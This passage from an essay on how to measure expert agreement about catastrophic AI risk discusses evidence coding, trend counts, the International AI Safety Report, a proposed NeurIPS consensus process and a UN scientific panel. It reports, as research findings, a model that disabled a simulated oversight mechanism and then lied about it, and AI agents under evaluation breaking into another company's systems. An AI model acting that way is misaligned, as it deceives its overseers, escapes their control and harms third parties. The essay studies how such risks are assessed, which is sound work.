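Coders could also record the evidence each paper offers instead of its conclusion. In the invented example, perhaps 45 of the 60 endorsing abstracts contain a single sentence of motivation, drawn from the same few well-known papers, and only 15 report something new. A count of evidence would distinguish those 15 from the rest, while an endorsement rate counts all 60 as equal and independent.

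Such a study needs a list of things that evidence could bear on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) provides one for loss of control, a route to catastrophe that it defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control impossible or extremely costly to regain. This would be possible if AI systems had sufficient capabilities, tended to use them harmfully, and were in a setting that gave them the opportunity. Coders could record which of these three conditions each paper tests, how it tests them, and whether the result makes the danger look more or less likely.

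Some of the experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe show how this would work:

- Researchers told a model to achieve a goal "at all costs". It disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. This is evidence of both a relevant capability and a harmful tendency, although the instruction invited trouble.
- Tests of whether models could copy themselves to new computers found that they did well at obtaining computing power but could not reliably pass identity checks. For the models tested, that counts as evidence against the necessary capability.
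- An agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent had learned the wrong goal, though one that threatened nobody.

These results don't depend on whether the experimenters fear a catastrophe. The approach would also include capabilities papers that never mention danger. For example, a paper showing that AI agents can complete longer tasks is evidence about the first condition, even if its authors wrote it to sell software.

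Such a study would also expose gaps. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers use automated metrics and 38% examine model internals, while fewer than 1% draw on deployed systems. The literature therefore contains much more evidence about models' capabilities and tendencies in tests than about the settings where people use AI.

A tally of evidence would not measure agreement. Someone would still have to judge how much each result matters, because one well-designed experiment can outweigh 20 poor ones. Researchers may also be quicker to publish a test in which a model deceives its users than one in which it behaves well, so a simple majority of results could mislead.

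### Repeating the count

A single count can't show whether opinion is changing. Repeating the study every year and comparing the overall endorsement rates would be badly misleading, because safety research grew from 34 of 6,946 papers in 2020 to 1,282 of 20,160 in 2025.

Suppose that in both years 4.7% of safety papers endorsed the claim and about one in 9,400 other papers rejected it, as in the 2025 example. With nobody any more or less worried than before, the expected results would be:

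| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing papers | 1.6 | 60 |
| Rejecting papers | 0.7 | 2 |
| Endorsements among all papers | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| Endorsements among papers with a position | 68% | 97% |

Journalists would report an emerging consensus even though only the amount of safety research had changed. The study can avoid this by tracking endorsement rates over time separately for safety papers and other papers.

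A trend within one group could be informative even if k remained unknown. In terms of odds, the formula becomes:

R / (1 − R) = k × p / (1 − p)

If k stays constant, the odds on the left change in proportion to the odds that a researcher accepts the statement. A fall from 30 endorsing papers per rejecting paper to 15 would mean that the odds of acceptance had halved, whatever they were to begin with.

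k probably doesn't stay constant, because fashions and conference rules affect what people publish. Following the same authors over time would help separate people who changed their minds from newcomers with different views. Each new edition of the study should also recode the old abstracts with the same model and rules as the new ones, so that improvements in coding aren't mistaken for changes in the field.

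### What an expert assessment does differently

All these designs try to infer what experts think from papers. In an expert assessment, a group of experts instead reads the evidence, argues about it and writes down what it can support, including where its members disagree.

Bengio and colleagues' report is the largest such assessment of risks from advanced AI. Governments commissioned the series after a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Specialists commented on early drafts. A full draft then went to a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior advisers, companies, and civil society groups. The writers decided which comments to accept.

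The section on loss of control gives no endorsement rate. It reports that some experts think outcomes as severe as human extinction are plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. It traces the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and how people will deploy it, and examines the evidence on each. This shows readers what would have to be true for either side to be right, which a percentage could not do.

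An assessment can also recruit people whose views a sample of abstracts would probably miss. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to answer the AI Impacts survey, and Geoffrey Hinton are both among the senior advisers.

Treating the report as a measure of agreement is open to serious objections. It gives no numbers for "some experts" and "others", so a reader can't tell whether experts are evenly split or only a few disagree. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, and final responsibility lies with the chair, Bengio, who has himself warned about loss of control. The review process limits how far his opinions could shape the result, but it doesn't remove the problem that someone has to choose the writers.

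Somebody also has to choose the sources. Bommasani notes that the first edition did not require peer review and relied on its authors to judge the quality of what they cited. A keyword search is a cruder way to select sources, but anyone can repeat it. The 2026 edition also has a narrower scope than the first, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. That scope is reasonable for studying catastrophe, but it decides in advance against any critic who thinks the omitted harms deserve priority.

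The report's main practical weakness is its age. It was published in February 2026 and uses evidence from before December 2025. It concludes that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control and that agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, but both conclusions are about AI systems that are now a year old.

### A consensus process at NeurIPS

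Bommasani regards the International AI Safety Report as the best available synthesis of evidence, but distinguishes synthesis from forming a consensus. A synthesis can record that experts disagree, while a consensus process is meant to show how much of that disagreement remains after sustained discussion.

His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors for expertise and for a balance of regions, disciplines, institutions and gender. The authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument rather than by vote. When they fail, they describe the remaining uncertainty in standard terms tied to a scale of probabilities. The reports can include rival interpretations and dissenting comments. Governments review the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science.

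For AI, Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS start with three inexpensive trials: a permanent working group, a track for papers that try to build consensus, and a conference debate with surveys of researchers before and after. The surveys could be especially useful here because they would ask the same people the same question twice. They might therefore show whether hearing the arguments brings researchers closer to agreement, which a count of abstracts can't show. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2024, far more than answered any of the surveys of AI researchers' views on catastrophe, but those who attended a debate on extinction would again be self-selected.

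Bommasani answers two objections. Many researchers may feel that a scientific conference should not deal with policy. He replies that NeurIPS already accepts policy papers, that peer review is itself a way of forming scientific consensus, and that the conference's scope has always expanded. Others may think AI researchers are too divided to agree on anything useful. He points out that climate scientists were divided too, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on the need for better measurements and on how to reduce the uncertainty.

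The replies are stronger for technical questions than for catastrophe. Climate scientists could settle some of their arguments by waiting for another decade of temperature records, but nobody wants to wait and see whether AI causes a catastrophe. Bommasani's own examples are narrower questions about which tests of AI models policymakers should trust and what thresholds should decide which models a law covers. A process that succeeded on both might still produce no findings about the probability of extinction.

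He also concedes the criticism that the climate panel's search for consensus can exclude or play down extreme possibilities, because experts agree most easily on expected outcomes with numbers attached. This criticism applies more strongly to AI, and those extreme possibilities are the subject of a study of catastrophic risk. The host raises the further difficulty that NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for funding and many of its participants work in that industry. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this, as they do for peer review.

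### The United Nations panel

Bommasani wrote his proposal before the United Nations set up a body with a similar purpose. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has 40 members from around the world, appointed by the General Assembly, and a mandate to document scientific consensus and disagreement. Its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, represents a "broad consensus" among the members, but no member has to endorse every point.

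It concludes that the gap between AI's capabilities and people's methods of managing the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which is close to a target statement. Forty experts agreed, more or less, to publish that sentence. It would be one endorsement at most in a count of abstracts, and the climate study's peer-review rule would exclude it.

The panel has also shown how assessors can respond to events. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. The panel's announcement of its findings, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, as saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. These are essentially the three conditions in the International AI Safety Report,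 which had found only early signs of them a few months before. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable.

Critics object to both the panel's wording and its independence. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's definition of AI omits the people who design and train it, and that this apparent neutrality is political. If he is right, the 40 members may have agreed partly by leaving out what they would have argued about. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. Byline Times is a small British outlet reporting on its own investigation, but the problem it alleges,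 of funding and selection, also affects the safety literature.

The two international assessments also share contributors. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and at least two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between separate groups would be.

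A study of AI papers could take its target statement from the UN panel's assessment, as Cook and colleagues took theirs from a climate assessment. A good candidate is the panel's finding that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. This is a claim about the present, so coders would not need to choose a probability or a date, and it bears directly on much of the research into alignment and control. It would also attract more informed disagreement than a forecast of extinction, since anyone who believed they had a reliable method would have a strong reason to publish it. However, a researcher can accept the finding and still think a catastrophe very unlikely, so even unanimous endorsement would not show how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. The panel's next annual report, due in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, may offer other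 candidates.
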